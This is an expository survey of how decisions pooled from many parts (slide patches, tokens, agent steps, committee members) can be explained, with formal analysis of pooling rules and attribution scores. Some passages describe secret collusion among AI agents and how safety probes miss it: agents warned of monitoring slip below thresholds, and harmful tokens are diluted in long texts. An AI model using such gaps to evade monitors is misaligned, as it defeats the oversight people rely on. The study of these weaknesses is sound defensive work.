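# Explaining decisions that arise from many parts: what evidence about tokens, steps and agents shows about the whole

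## Parts, pooled decisions and what an explanation has to show

Many AI systems reach a single decision by combining many parts. For example, a scanned tissue slide is too large for a neural network to process at once, so diagnostic software cuts it into hundreds to tens of thousands of patches (Li and Su, 2026, *GCE-MIL*) and returns one diagnosis for the whole slide. A pathologist can say what any patch contains, but it is harder to tell whether a collection of such observations explains the diagnosis, because the diagnosis depends on all the patches together.

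*A Survey of Pathology Foundation Model* (Xiong, Chen and Sung, 2025) describes the usual two-stage pipeline in detail. A pretrained network turns each patch into a vector of numbers. A second network combines these into one vector for the slide, and a classifier assigns the label. Training uses only slide labels because having experts mark every patch would cost too much. Learning from sets of items when only the set has a label is called multiple-instance learning. The set is called a bag, and its items are called instances.

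A pooling rule is the function that turns many part scores or part vectors into one decision. It can be a maximum, a mean or a learned weighted average. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) proposed a learned version in which a small network gives each instance an attention weight and the weights sum to one. The paper also suggested using high weights to find the instances behind a positive label. The weights, displayed as a heat map over the slide, then serve as an attribution, a score for how much each part contributed to the decision.

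### The same form in texts, agent runs and groups

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Two common tools for reading activations are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active entries, called features, from a large dictionary, so researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. They usually have another language model write a short description of each feature from the passages where it is most active. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses autoencoders that turn an activation of 3,584 numbers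 into 128 active features out of 32,768.

Token readings, like patch vectors, have to be pooled before they yield a verdict on a text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this: use only the last token, average the token scores, or learn the weights. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes that flag prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. A probe flags a prompt when the pooled score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but causes the probe to miss more attacks.

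Here, an agent is a language model that works in a loop: it takes in an observation, reasons, acts (often by calling a tool) and receives the result. Its trajectory is the full record of this process, in order. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write the trajectory as $(s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, s_T)$, with a state, an action and an observation at each step, and define success and failure on the whole sequence. An agent that books flights can make a dozen reasonable tool calls and still fail because it carried a wrong date from one step to the next.

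With several agents, each part is an agent and the decision belongs to the group. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulate committees of three to eight agents that talk for four rounds and then vote between two options, while some members may be secretly steering the vote. Each message can look harmless, with the collusion visible only in the overall pattern. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, run a probe on every agent and combine the scores to judge whether any subgroup is colluding, without knowing in advance which one. Both the committee's vote and the monitor's verdict on the committee are system decisions that need explaining.

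Many of these studies report their results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can hide failures that appear when a detector is used with one. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Das and colleagues in which the experimenters warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The AUROC barely changed, but the probe caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold. This can happen because the colluding agents' scores can fall below the threshold while still ranking above those of honest agents.

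### Three questions that studies run together

An explanation of a pooled decision faces three separate tests. The first is whether each part can be interpreted, the second is whether those interpretations are enough to reproduce the system's decision, and the third is whether evidence about the parts still holds when their number or arrangement changes. Passing one test doesn't show that the explanation passes the others.

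**Reading a part.** A reading such as "this patch contains tumour" or "this agent has decided to collude" should be true of the part it describes. A high AUROC is weak evidence that it is true if the positive and negative cases also differ in some other way. In earlier collusion benchmarks, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents who received the same instruction and refused it. The published probe recipe did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its negative examples separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the experimenters removed the instruction from the context. They acknowledge that part of this fall may come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input. Even so, the apparent readings of agents' decisions were mostly readings of their prompts.

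A correct decision about the whole also does not show that the readings of the parts are correct. Ilse and colleagues cite earlier tests of methods that classify each instance and then combine the results. Those methods had low accuracy on individual instances, and different methods disagreed about which instances were positive.

Li and Su give two definitions that make it possible to test whether a set of patches reproduces a model's decision. Let $f(X)$ be the model's output on the full bag of patches $X$, and let $S$ be a chosen set of those patches. The set is sufficient if the output on $S$ alone stays close to the original, $|f(X_S) - f(X)| \le \delta_s$. It is necessary if removing it changes the output substantially, $|f(X_{\neg S}) - f(X)| \ge \delta_n$, where $X_{\neg S}$ contains the patches outside $S$.

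The patches with the highest attention weights did poorly on both counts. Across nine datasets and nine models, keeping only those patches lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, by 0.078. Removing them changed it by only 0.033. Redundancy in the tissue explains at least some of this. On BRACS, a set of breast tissue slides, Li and Su searched for non-overlapping groups of patches that each preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. With their search set to $k=8$, about 73% of validation slides had two or more such groups. A heat map can therefore correctly highlight one group even though the decision may not need it.

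"Sufficient" also has a stricter meaning. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a set of input features as a sufficient reason if fixing those features keeps the prediction the same whatever values the rest take. Li and Su delete the other patches and never vary them, so a set can pass their deletion test and fail the stricter one. For example, eight benign patches might preserve a benign diagnosis on their own but not next to a patch full of tumour.

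Both definitions concern parts, and a reading of a part usually contains much less information than the part itself. Keeping eight patches gives the classifier eight full vectors, which a heat map or a list of descriptions doesn't provide. An explanation made of readings therefore has to meet a harder standard. Someone who has only the readings and the pooling rule should reach the same decision. This is easy when the system only pools scores for the parts, but much harder when it pools vectors and classifies the result.

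In a small example from Der and colleagues, a chatbot wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The most active token features, summed over the answer, correctly related to digits and numerical reasoning, but none concerned the error. A sparse autoencoder trained on the average activation over the whole answer did have an active feature for incorrect answers to puzzles of this type. Der and colleagues picked the example by hand, so it shows that the most active token features can miss such an error, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

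Suppose a probe wrongly fires on one harmless token in 10,000, and a single firing token is enough to flag a text. If the errors were independent, the probe would flag about 1% of harmless texts of 100 tokens and about 63% of those with 10,000 tokens, even though its accuracy on each token is the same. Averaging the scores avoids this problem but creates another, because one harmful sentence in a long document hardly changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones, and that learned attention weights led to too many false alarms on long prompts.

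The arrangement of parts can affect a decision even when their number does not. In *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) keep every patch vector of a slide but shuffle the coordinates, which preserves the tissue's composition and changes which patches are neighbours. A model that never receives coordinates must return the same output for both versions. Giving a model the coordinates does not guarantee that it learns to use them. On an artificial task in which the label depended on spatial structure, one architecture reached an AUROC of 0.684 when the researchers trained its composition and neighbourhood branches together, and 0.987 when they trained the composition branch first and froze it. If a decision depends on neighbourhoods, even a complete and correct list of patch readings would not fully explain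 it, because the list is identical before and after the shuffle.

### Where a reading sits and what it concerns

A probe score at token 400 can depend on earlier tokens as well as token 400, because at each layer a language model updates the activation at a token using the activations at earlier tokens. For models that process text from left to right, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the activation at position $t$ is a function of tokens 1 to $t$ only.

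In principle, the activation at the last token identifies the entire prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of this type, two different prompts give different activations at the last token, with probability one over the random starting weights. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same activation. But the prompt is not necessarily easy to extract. The paper's algorithm for rebuilding the text uses the activations at every position in a layer, and a small probe on one activation will recover far less.

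Measurements on ordinary text suggest that the carry-over is large in practice too. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. They also show that the training objective of a standard sparse autoencoder treats positions as independent, which conflicts with that figure. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a feature becomes active, the signal along its direction persists in the activations of later tokens. Some positions also hold more information about earlier tokens than others. Der and colleagues cite a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that the activation at a full stop contains summary information about the sentence before it.

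A bright token on a heat map may mark where the model stored information from words many lines earlier, so deleting that token may change little. Averaging scores over tokens can count one early statement many times, because its trace remains in everything after it. Earlier information also carries forward in agent runs and committees, at a larger scale. Each step of a run normally has the earlier steps in its context, and each member of Mohsin and Rahman's committees receives all earlier messages before writing its own.

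In the pipeline that Xiong and colleagues describe, the first network encodes each image patch separately. Unlike a token activation, the resulting vector depends only on that patch's pixels, so whatever is read from it is about that piece of tissue. This no longer holds once a later network mixes the patches. The slide encoder of Prov-GigaPath, a large pathology model, outputs a vector for each patch after such mixing, so each vector can also carry information about other patches, which is the same difficulty that token activations raise.

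### Two meanings of "global explanation"

Writing on explainable AI already uses the words "local" and "global", but its usage can mislead here. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls a method local if it explains an individual prediction and global if it describes how features affect predictions on average. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines a local explanation as one that covers a single decision or a subset of decisions, and a global explanation as a model that approximates the original system. Bassan and colleagues give formal definitions, in which a local sufficient reason holds for one input and a global one, in the strict version, must hold for every possible input.

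In all of these, "global" means across inputs. A slide, a long text or an agent's run has many parts but leads to one decision, so an explanation of that decision is local in the standard vocabulary, even if it covers thousands of patches. Knowing that a model relies on the amount of tumour in most slides does not establish why it called this slide malignant, and a full explanation of this slide does not show how the model behaves in general. "System decision" is the safer term for the output that depends on all the parts together.

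### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have used seven main study designs to test inferences from a system's parts to its decisions. Some only record what happens, which can show that a measurement predicts an outcome. Others change a part and run the system again, which can show that the decision depends on that part when the other parts are unchanged.

| Design | What researchers do | What it could establish in principle |
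|---|---|---|
| Tests with known answers | Use bags in which they know the label of every part | Whether readings or attributions pick out the right parts |
| Comparisons of pooling rules | Keep the underlying activations and change the rule or the length of the text | How far the decision depends on the rule, and whether it survives a change in the number of parts |
| Span-level features | Train sparse autoencoders on averages over a turn or document | Whether the whole has describable properties that token features miss |
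| Deletion and resampling | Remove a passage, or have the model rewrite a reasoning step, and compare the results | Whether the decision depends on that part, given the others |
| Replayed agent runs | Restart a run from a chosen step with a different action | Which steps could have changed the outcome |
| Activation studies of agents | Apply probes or features throughout a run | Whether activations predict a decision before the agent acts on it |
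| Group experiments | Vary the members of a group or their communication | Whether the behaviour of the group follows from that of its members alone |

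## When scores for the parts determine the decision

Correct labels for every part are enough to work out a system's decision only if they contain everything the pooling rule uses. In multiple-instance learning, researchers have to assume a rule before they train a model, because their data contain labels only for whole bags. *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* (Foulds and Frank, 2010) compares the rules the field had tried, which differ a good deal in what the labels must contain.

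### From part labels to a bag label

Dietterich and colleagues introduced the oldest rule in 1997, for predicting whether a molecule smells of musk. A molecule can take several shapes, and they assumed that it has the smell if at least one shape binds to a certain target site. If $y_k$ is the hidden label of part $k$, equal to 1 for a positive part and 0 for a negative one, the label of the bag is

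$$Y = \max_k y_k .$$

The decision is positive if at least one part is positive and negative otherwise, so the part labels determine the decision. The decision determines the part labels only when it is negative, because every part must then be negative. If the decision is positive, any part could be responsible. Xiong and colleagues still gave this rule in 2025 as a standard formulation for tissue slides.

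Other decisions depend on how many positive parts there are. Let $n_c(X)$ be the number of parts of kind $c$ in bag $X$. Under a threshold rule,

$$Y = 1 \iff n_c(X) \ge t_c \ \text{ for every required kind } c .$$

If each part is labeled with its kind, counting the labels is enough to determine this decision. Foulds and Frank also describe a version with an upper limit, $t_c \le n_c(X) \le z_c$. Counting still works, but adding a part of kind $c$ can make one bag positive and another negative, so no fixed score for that part could express both effects.

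A required combination of kinds is the case in which every threshold equals one:

$$Y = 1 \iff n_c(X) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } c \in C .$$

The review's example is a photograph cut into segments. The photograph shows a beach if at least one segment is sand and at least one is water. A scene with only sand would be a desert, and one with only water an ocean. The labels "sand" and "water" therefore determine whether the photograph shows a beach. Labelling each segment as "beach" or "not beach" would fail because no single segment makes a scene a beach.

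Under the collective rule, all parts contribute equally, and the probability of a positive bag is the average of the part probabilities:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Pr(y_k = 1 \mid x_k) .$$

When a decision depends on the average of the parts' probabilities, a reader can work it out from the exact probabilities but not from yes-or-no labels alone. A bag of parts with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 averages 0.53, and a bag with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 averages 0.43, so a cut-off of 0.5 puts them in different classes. After rounding, though, both bags have two positive parts and one negative part. A weighted version multiplies each probability by a weight $w(x_k)$, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights, so the reader also needs the weights.

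None of these formulas covers a decision that depends on how the parts are arranged, although Foulds and Frank list one rule that does, based on the distances between parts.

The formulas describe the true label, but a trained model may compute something else. Foulds and Frank note that several methods did very well on the musk data without strictly following the one-positive-part rule, which its inventors had thought necessary for that data. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which rule a model has learned.

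### Decisions as functions of a sum

The counting rules all work in the same way: turn each part into numbers, add them up, and decide from the totals. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that this form is very general. If the possible elements of a set can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a function $f$ ignores the order of the elements exactly when it has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

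for some functions $\phi$ and $\rho$. The proof uses a code. Give the element with number $c(x)$ the value $\phi(x) = 4^{-c(x)}$. Written in base 4, the sum then has a 1 in the position of every element that is present and a 0 everywhere else. It identifies the set completely, and $\rho$ can assign any answer to it.

The result is weaker when the elements vary continuously, as patch vectors do. For such elements, Zaheer and colleagues proved it only for sets of a fixed size and conjectured that it also held when the size varies. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) corrected the conjecture. According to the summary in *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019), some order-independent functions on such elements have no sum decomposition, but a continuous function on sets of up to $p$ elements has one that uses a sum of $p$ dimensions.

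It is tempting to conclude that a decision of this form splits into contributions from the parts. What adds up, however, is the input to $\rho$. When a part $x$ joins other parts whose total is $s$, the decision changes by

$$\rho(s + \phi(x)) - \rho(s),$$

which depends on $s$ unless $\rho$ is a straight line. Suppose $\phi(x)$ is 1 for a suspicious part and 0 for any other. If $\rho$ returns 1 for every total of at least one, the decision is an OR. If it requires a total of two, the decision on a pair of parts is an AND, and if it returns 1 for odd totals, the decision is an exclusive-or. The part values are identical in all three cases, so someone who knows every $\phi(x)$ perfectly still cannot state the decision without also knowing $\rho$.

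The theorem also puts almost no limit on how complicated $\rho$ may be. In the base-4 code, $\rho$ is a lookup table with an entry for every possible set. Even texts fit the form, since a sequence of tokens becomes a set once each token is paired with its position. So the fact that a model adds up vectors is no evidence that its decisions are easy to break down.

### Attention pooling and additive pooling

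Attention pooling has this structure. If the weighting network gives patch vector $h_i$ the raw score $u_i$, the attention weight is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)} .$$

A classifier $g$, usually a neural network with non-linear steps, then acts on the weighted sum, so the output is $g\big(\sum_i a_i h_i\big)$. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, proposed to swap the order of the two operations:

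$$\text{attention: } \; g\Big(\sum_i a_i h_i\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } \; \sum_i g(a_i h_i) .$$

They gave several reasons not to read the attention weights as contributions. A weight is never negative, so benign tissue that resembles cancer can get a high weight as evidence against cancer and look the same as a tumour on a heat map. With three or more classes, a weight also doesn't show which class the patch supports. And two tumour patches with moderate weights may be decisive together once $g$ combines them, which can't be seen from either weight. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) adds that patches with low attention can still contribute a lot to the prediction because of the non-linear steps.

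In the additive model, $g(a_i h_i)$ gives patch $i$ a signed score for each class. The patch scores for a class sum exactly to its logit, which the model later converts into a probability. The probabilities do not add up in this way. The colours on the heat maps do not either, because Javed and colleagues squeeze each patch score into the range from 0 to 1 before displaying it.

The patch scores depend on one another even though their sum is exact. The denominator of $a_i$ contains the raw scores of all patches, so a patch's score changes when the other patches' raw scores change. Suppose two patches have equal raw scores, each is described by a single number, $h_1 = 8$ and $h_2 = 2$, and $g$ returns its input unchanged. Both weights are 1/2, the patch scores are 4 and 1, and the output is 5. If the second patch is deleted, the first gets the full weight and the output rises to 8. The second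 patch had therefore lowered the output by 3, despite its score of +1.

The restriction on $g$ could reduce accuracy, because $g$ can no longer combine evidence from different patches. Javed and colleagues measured the effect by making additive versions of three existing models. One averages the patch vectors, one uses attention, and the third, TransMIL, is a transformer that mixes information between patches before pooling them. They tested each model on detecting the spread of breast cancer (Camelyon16) and on distinguishing subtypes of lung and kidney cancer. The table gives the AUROC of each original model, then that of its additive version.

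| Model | Breast cancer spread | Lung subtypes | Kidney subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.707 → 0.687 | 0.925 → 0.924 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| Attention | 0.750 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.941 | 0.978 → 0.983 |
| TransMIL | 0.775 → 0.844 | 0.932 → 0.934 | 0.983 → 0.986 |

The additive version had a higher AUROC in five of the nine comparisons and a lower one in four, including all three with mean pooling. The losses were small, at most 0.020. Both large gains were on Camelyon16, which has only 129 test slides, and the paper reports no error bars. Javed and colleagues suggest that the additive restriction reduces overfitting on small datasets.

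There is little sign that the additive form hurts performance here, but these tasks also suit it. A single patch of tumour can settle whether cancer has spread, and a patch often shows its subtype by itself. A diagnosis that required two kinds of tissue to occur together would be a harder test. Javed and colleagues accept that the additive form can express fewer functions but report finding no practical case where this mattered. The additive TransMIL also mixes information between patches before summing their scores, so a patch's score may reflect tissue elsewhere on the slide.

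### Two parts and three rules

Different ways of scoring a part can give different scores even when there are only two parts. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) describes two simple scores. The first is the model's output on part $i$ alone, $v(\{i\})$. The second is the leave-one-out effect, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, where $N$ is the set of all parts.

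The Shapley value takes every context into account. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain it as a random process: put the parts in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each part with the change it causes on arrival. Averaged over all orders of $n$ parts, the credit is

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

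The Shapley values of all the parts sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the output for the full bag and for the empty one. The interaction between two parts is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting their separate effects:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset) .$$

In the table, both parts are present in the input, and an absent part counts as 0. Each rule treats the two parts alike, so one entry per score covers both.

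| Rule | Output with no part, one part, both parts | Part alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

When either of two parts is enough for the decision (OR), deleting one changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, as if neither mattered. When the decision requires both parts (AND), testing each part alone also gives both a score of zero. Early and colleagues propose averaging each part's leave-one-out score and its score when tested alone, which for two parts gives exactly the Shapley value. The average avoids both zeros, but it is 1/2 for OR and for AND, so Shapley values alone don't show whether one part would have been enough or both were needed. The interaction distinguishes the two cases because it is negative when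 either part can replace the other and positive when both are needed. For exclusive-or, the Shapley values are zero even though adding or removing either part always flips the decision.

A formula in Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Understand*, shows where the tie comes from. They split the output into one term for every group of parts,

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T), \qquad \mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|} ,$$

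so the Shapley value divides each group's term equally among its members. For OR, a part gets its own term of 1 plus half of the pair's −1. For AND, it gets 0 plus half of 1. Both come to 1/2, and the division has removed the information about which terms produced it.

In the same paper, a language model that rates film reviews gives "Her acting never fails to impress" a score of +0.98. "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative term, but the pair has a strongly positive one. Masking "never" drops the score to −0.96. Leave-one-out therefore gives "never" a large positive score in this review, although its own term is strongly negative.

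All of these numbers depend on what replaces an absent part. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses random values. If a fair coin flip replaces each absent part in the table, the average output with neither part known is 3/4 for OR and 1/4 for AND. The Shapley values become 1/8 for OR and 3/8 for AND, so they are no longer equal. The rule still can't be identified from them, since a model that added 1/4 for each part present would also give 1/8. The interactions keep their signs but shrink to −1/4 for OR, 1/4 for AND and −1/2 for exclusive-or.

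Scores for pairs have the same problem as scores for single parts. Aghilar and colleagues study an exclusive-or of three parts, again with random replacement. If any part is unknown, the average output is 1/2 whatever the others are, so the whole effect belongs to the three parts jointly. They prove that some established pair scores are zero for every pair in this case. Other scores, including the widely used Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4, which a reader would mistake for pairwise effects.

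Javed and colleagues present a theorem that the patch scores from additive pooling are proportional to Shapley values. The theorem holds if the attention weights keep their original values when patches are removed, but fails if the model recomputes the weights, as it would on a smaller bag. In the earlier example, with an empty bag scoring 0, the patch scores are 4 and 1, but the Shapley values with recomputed weights are 5.5 and −0.5.

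### The cost of finding interactions

Computing every interaction exactly takes one model run per subset of parts. Twenty parts have about a million subsets and thirty have about a billion, so the exact computation becomes impossible with far fewer parts than a tissue slide has. Measuring only pairs still takes about 50 million runs for a slide with 10,000 patches, because each pair's interaction within the full slide requires a separate run with both patches deleted.

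Practical methods assume that most interactions are negligible. Kang and colleagues checked this on three tasks with about 20 inputs each, few enough to run the model on every subset. A few thousand terms were enough to reproduce the output almost perfectly. If only $K$ terms matter and none involves more than $t$ of the $n$ parts, their algorithm needs on the order of $K t \log n$ model runs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that scales to about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

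SPEX still needs a lot of computation to explain a single decision. According to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, it takes about 20,000 model runs to explain one decision on 100 inputs with interactions of up to five, though there are 79 million possible groups of up to five inputs. Their own method needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It masks random subsets of the input, trains a set of decision trees to predict the language model's output, and reads the interactions off the trees.

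The saving also depends on the assumption that an important group usually contains smaller important groups. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, Butler and colleagues found that when they dropped one member from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time. The assumption fails for an exclusive-or of three parts, which, in the mathematical terms that ProxySPEX uses, has a three-part interaction and nothing for its pairs or single parts. The longest inputs tested had 512 words, so it is an open question whether the pattern holds for a slide or an agent's trajectory.

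Leave-one-out effects take much less computation. Computing them directly takes one run per part. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the effect of deleting each token, using a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt. This guarantee requires a stability condition, roughly that the effects of combined changes shrink quickly as the combinations get larger. Measurements on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with this condition. Faster computation doesn't change what leave-one-out measures, so if two passages each suffice for an answer, both still get an effect of zero.

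### Longer inputs

The longer a text is, the less a few harmful tokens raise its mean score. Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens an average score of 0.01 and ten harmful tokens the maximum score of 1. In a text of 100 tokens, the ten harmful ones raise the mean from 0.01 to 0.109. In a text of 900,000 tokens, they raise it to only 0.010011.

That difference is too small to detect even with perfect knowledge of the background. If ordinary scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean over 900,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.00005, and the ten tokens shift it by about a fifth of that. In the short text, they shift the mean by about 20 times its standard deviation. About 90,000 tokens would have to score 1 to move the long text's mean as far as the ten tokens move the short text's.

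The maximum keeps the ten tokens visible, but false alarms accumulate, as they did for the probe that fired on one harmless token in 10,000. With an independent chance $p$ per token, the chance of at least one false alarm among $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $n = 900{,}000$, this probability is about 59%. Reducing it to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 90 million per token.

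Zaheer and colleagues found that the same formula applied to a task that didn't involve detection, in which their model added up handwritten digits from a set of images. A good classifier misreads about 1% of such images, so the chance of at least one mistake among 50 is about 40%, which closely matched the error rate they observed.

Choosing between a rule that uses the maximum score and one that requires a set number of alarms depends on how a probe's errors cluster, which its error rate on single tokens does not show. With the numbers above, the expected number of false alarms in a harmless text is 0.9. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 4 in 100 million, so a rule that required ten alarms would catch the ten harmful tokens and almost never flag a harmless text. But neighbouring activations share most of their context, so a probe that misclassifies one token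 is likely to misclassify the next. If false alarms always came in runs of ten, at the same overall rate, about 9% of harmless texts would contain a run. Both rules would flag those texts, so the false alarm rate would fall from 59% to 9% for the maximum but rise from almost zero to 9% for the count of ten.

Attention pooling has its own length effect. Ten tokens hold half of the total weight only if their raw scores exceed those of the other tokens by about 2.2 in a text of 100 tokens, or by about 11.4 in one of 900,000. In the version that Ilse and colleagues proposed, the raw score is $\mathbf{w}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h})$. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the trained parameters $\mathbf{w}$ limit that gap, so beyond some length ten tokens cannot get half of the weight, however clear their evidence is.

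## The argument over whether understanding the parts is enough

A rule such as taking the maximum is simple enough to apply by hand, so someone with the right scores for the parts can work out the decision. Many AI systems combine their parts in far more complicated ways. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that understanding every part and connection in such a system does not guarantee understanding the whole.

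Wentworth uses a neural network as his example. A person can know how a transistor switches a current, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a network from scratch. That person understands all the pieces and how they connect, but still doesn't know what is going on inside the trained network.

Wentworth makes the same point about oversight. Someone could watch each logic gate while a program runs and confirm that it does nothing suspicious, but this would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously. Nobody proposes to explain AI one transistor at a time, but people do propose having thousands of researchers interpret one small circuit each. Wentworth argues that as the number of pieces grows, more of the difficulty lies in combining them.

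### What the example proves

One counterexample refutes the claim that understanding the parts and their connections always brings an understanding of the whole. It doesn't show that understanding the whole this way is impossible, or even rare. In additive models, for instance, the output is by design the sum of the scores for the parts.

The example is also more extreme than the proposals it is used against. Everything on Wentworth's list would be the same for two networks that the same code had trained on different data, so the list can't explain why they behave differently. They differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adding the weights to the list would account for the difference but hardly improve anyone's understanding. With enough time, a person could use the weights to calculate any output by hand and still not know why the network produced it.

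An explanation has to let someone reach the same decision as the system, and it has to be short enough for a person to follow. A complete list of the system's weights and operations meets the first requirement but is too long to meet the second.

Wentworth's critics mostly accept his logic but dispute how much follows from it. One reply is that people can choose to build systems that are understandable from their parts, and often do, so combining the parts is mainly an engineering job. Chip factories have billions of components and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, yet engineers know how to work on them. This reply applies better to systems whose makers choose the parts, such as a team of agents with fixed roles, than to a trained network, because ordinary training rewards good outputs whether or not people can understand the parts that produce them. Another participant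 doubted that people understand even factories and large software projects well enough to guarantee how they will behave.

A second reply is that low-level knowledge makes higher-level abstractions possible. Someone who knows how a transistor works can treat it as a switch, ignore the physics and study how switches form a memory. But engineers designed circuits so that transistors would act as switches, whereas researchers have to discover the useful units in a trained network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls this a core open problem, because the obvious candidates, such as neurons and attention heads, often don't match any clear function.

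A large system may stay understandable if its parts affect one another only through a few simple channels. People who want to split hard problems among many agents generally count on language to be such a channel. Wentworth thinks language loses too much, since a client may fail to tell a seller what they want even though both understand all the words. A simple channel can also carry a serious error, like the wrong date in the flight-booking example.

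### Wholes that have to be run

The behaviour of a system can follow entirely from its parts even when there is no shortcut for predicting it. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if it can be derived from the external conditions and the rule by which the parts change, "but only by simulation". In a closed system without randomness, the only external condition is the starting state.

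Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. In a square of four living cells, each has three living neighbours and no outside cell has more than two, so anyone can work out without running the game that the square never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows irregularly and throws off smaller moving patterns called gliders. It settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps, and as far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find this out was to run all the steps. Both patterns follow the same rule, so the need for simulation depends on the starting pattern and the question as well as on the system.

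It is usually hard to prove that no shortcut exists. Bedau knew of no proof for the R pentomino and relied on experience. There is a proof for the general question. Because the Game of Life can imitate any computer, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson and others that Bedau's definition of weak emergence only describes the limits of human knowledge. Bedau had tried to rule out this reading by basing the definition on which derivations exist, so even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate the system. On either reading, a simulation produces so much accidental detail that nobody can survey it, and the detail can hide a simpler explanation of the whole.

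Researchers do find simpler explanations of this kind by experimenting on the whole system. Bedau describes a simulated population in which each organism has genes for its behaviour and one for its own mutation rate. He and his coworkers suspected that evolution would balance the need to keep useful genes against the need to try new ones. Mutation rates did fall to between roughly one in 1,000 and one in 100, the range in which earlier experiments had found that populations did best. When the experimenters scrambled every organism's behavioural genes, leaving no useful genes to keep, the average mutation rate rose sharply and later fell back. They could predict and test this pattern without tracing it through the individual organisms.

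### Parts that can be studied separately

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked when a complex system can be understood piece by piece. He accepted that the parts and their interactions determine the whole, but noted that it may be hard to infer the whole from them. This is much easier in systems he called nearly decomposable, in which parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. Each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

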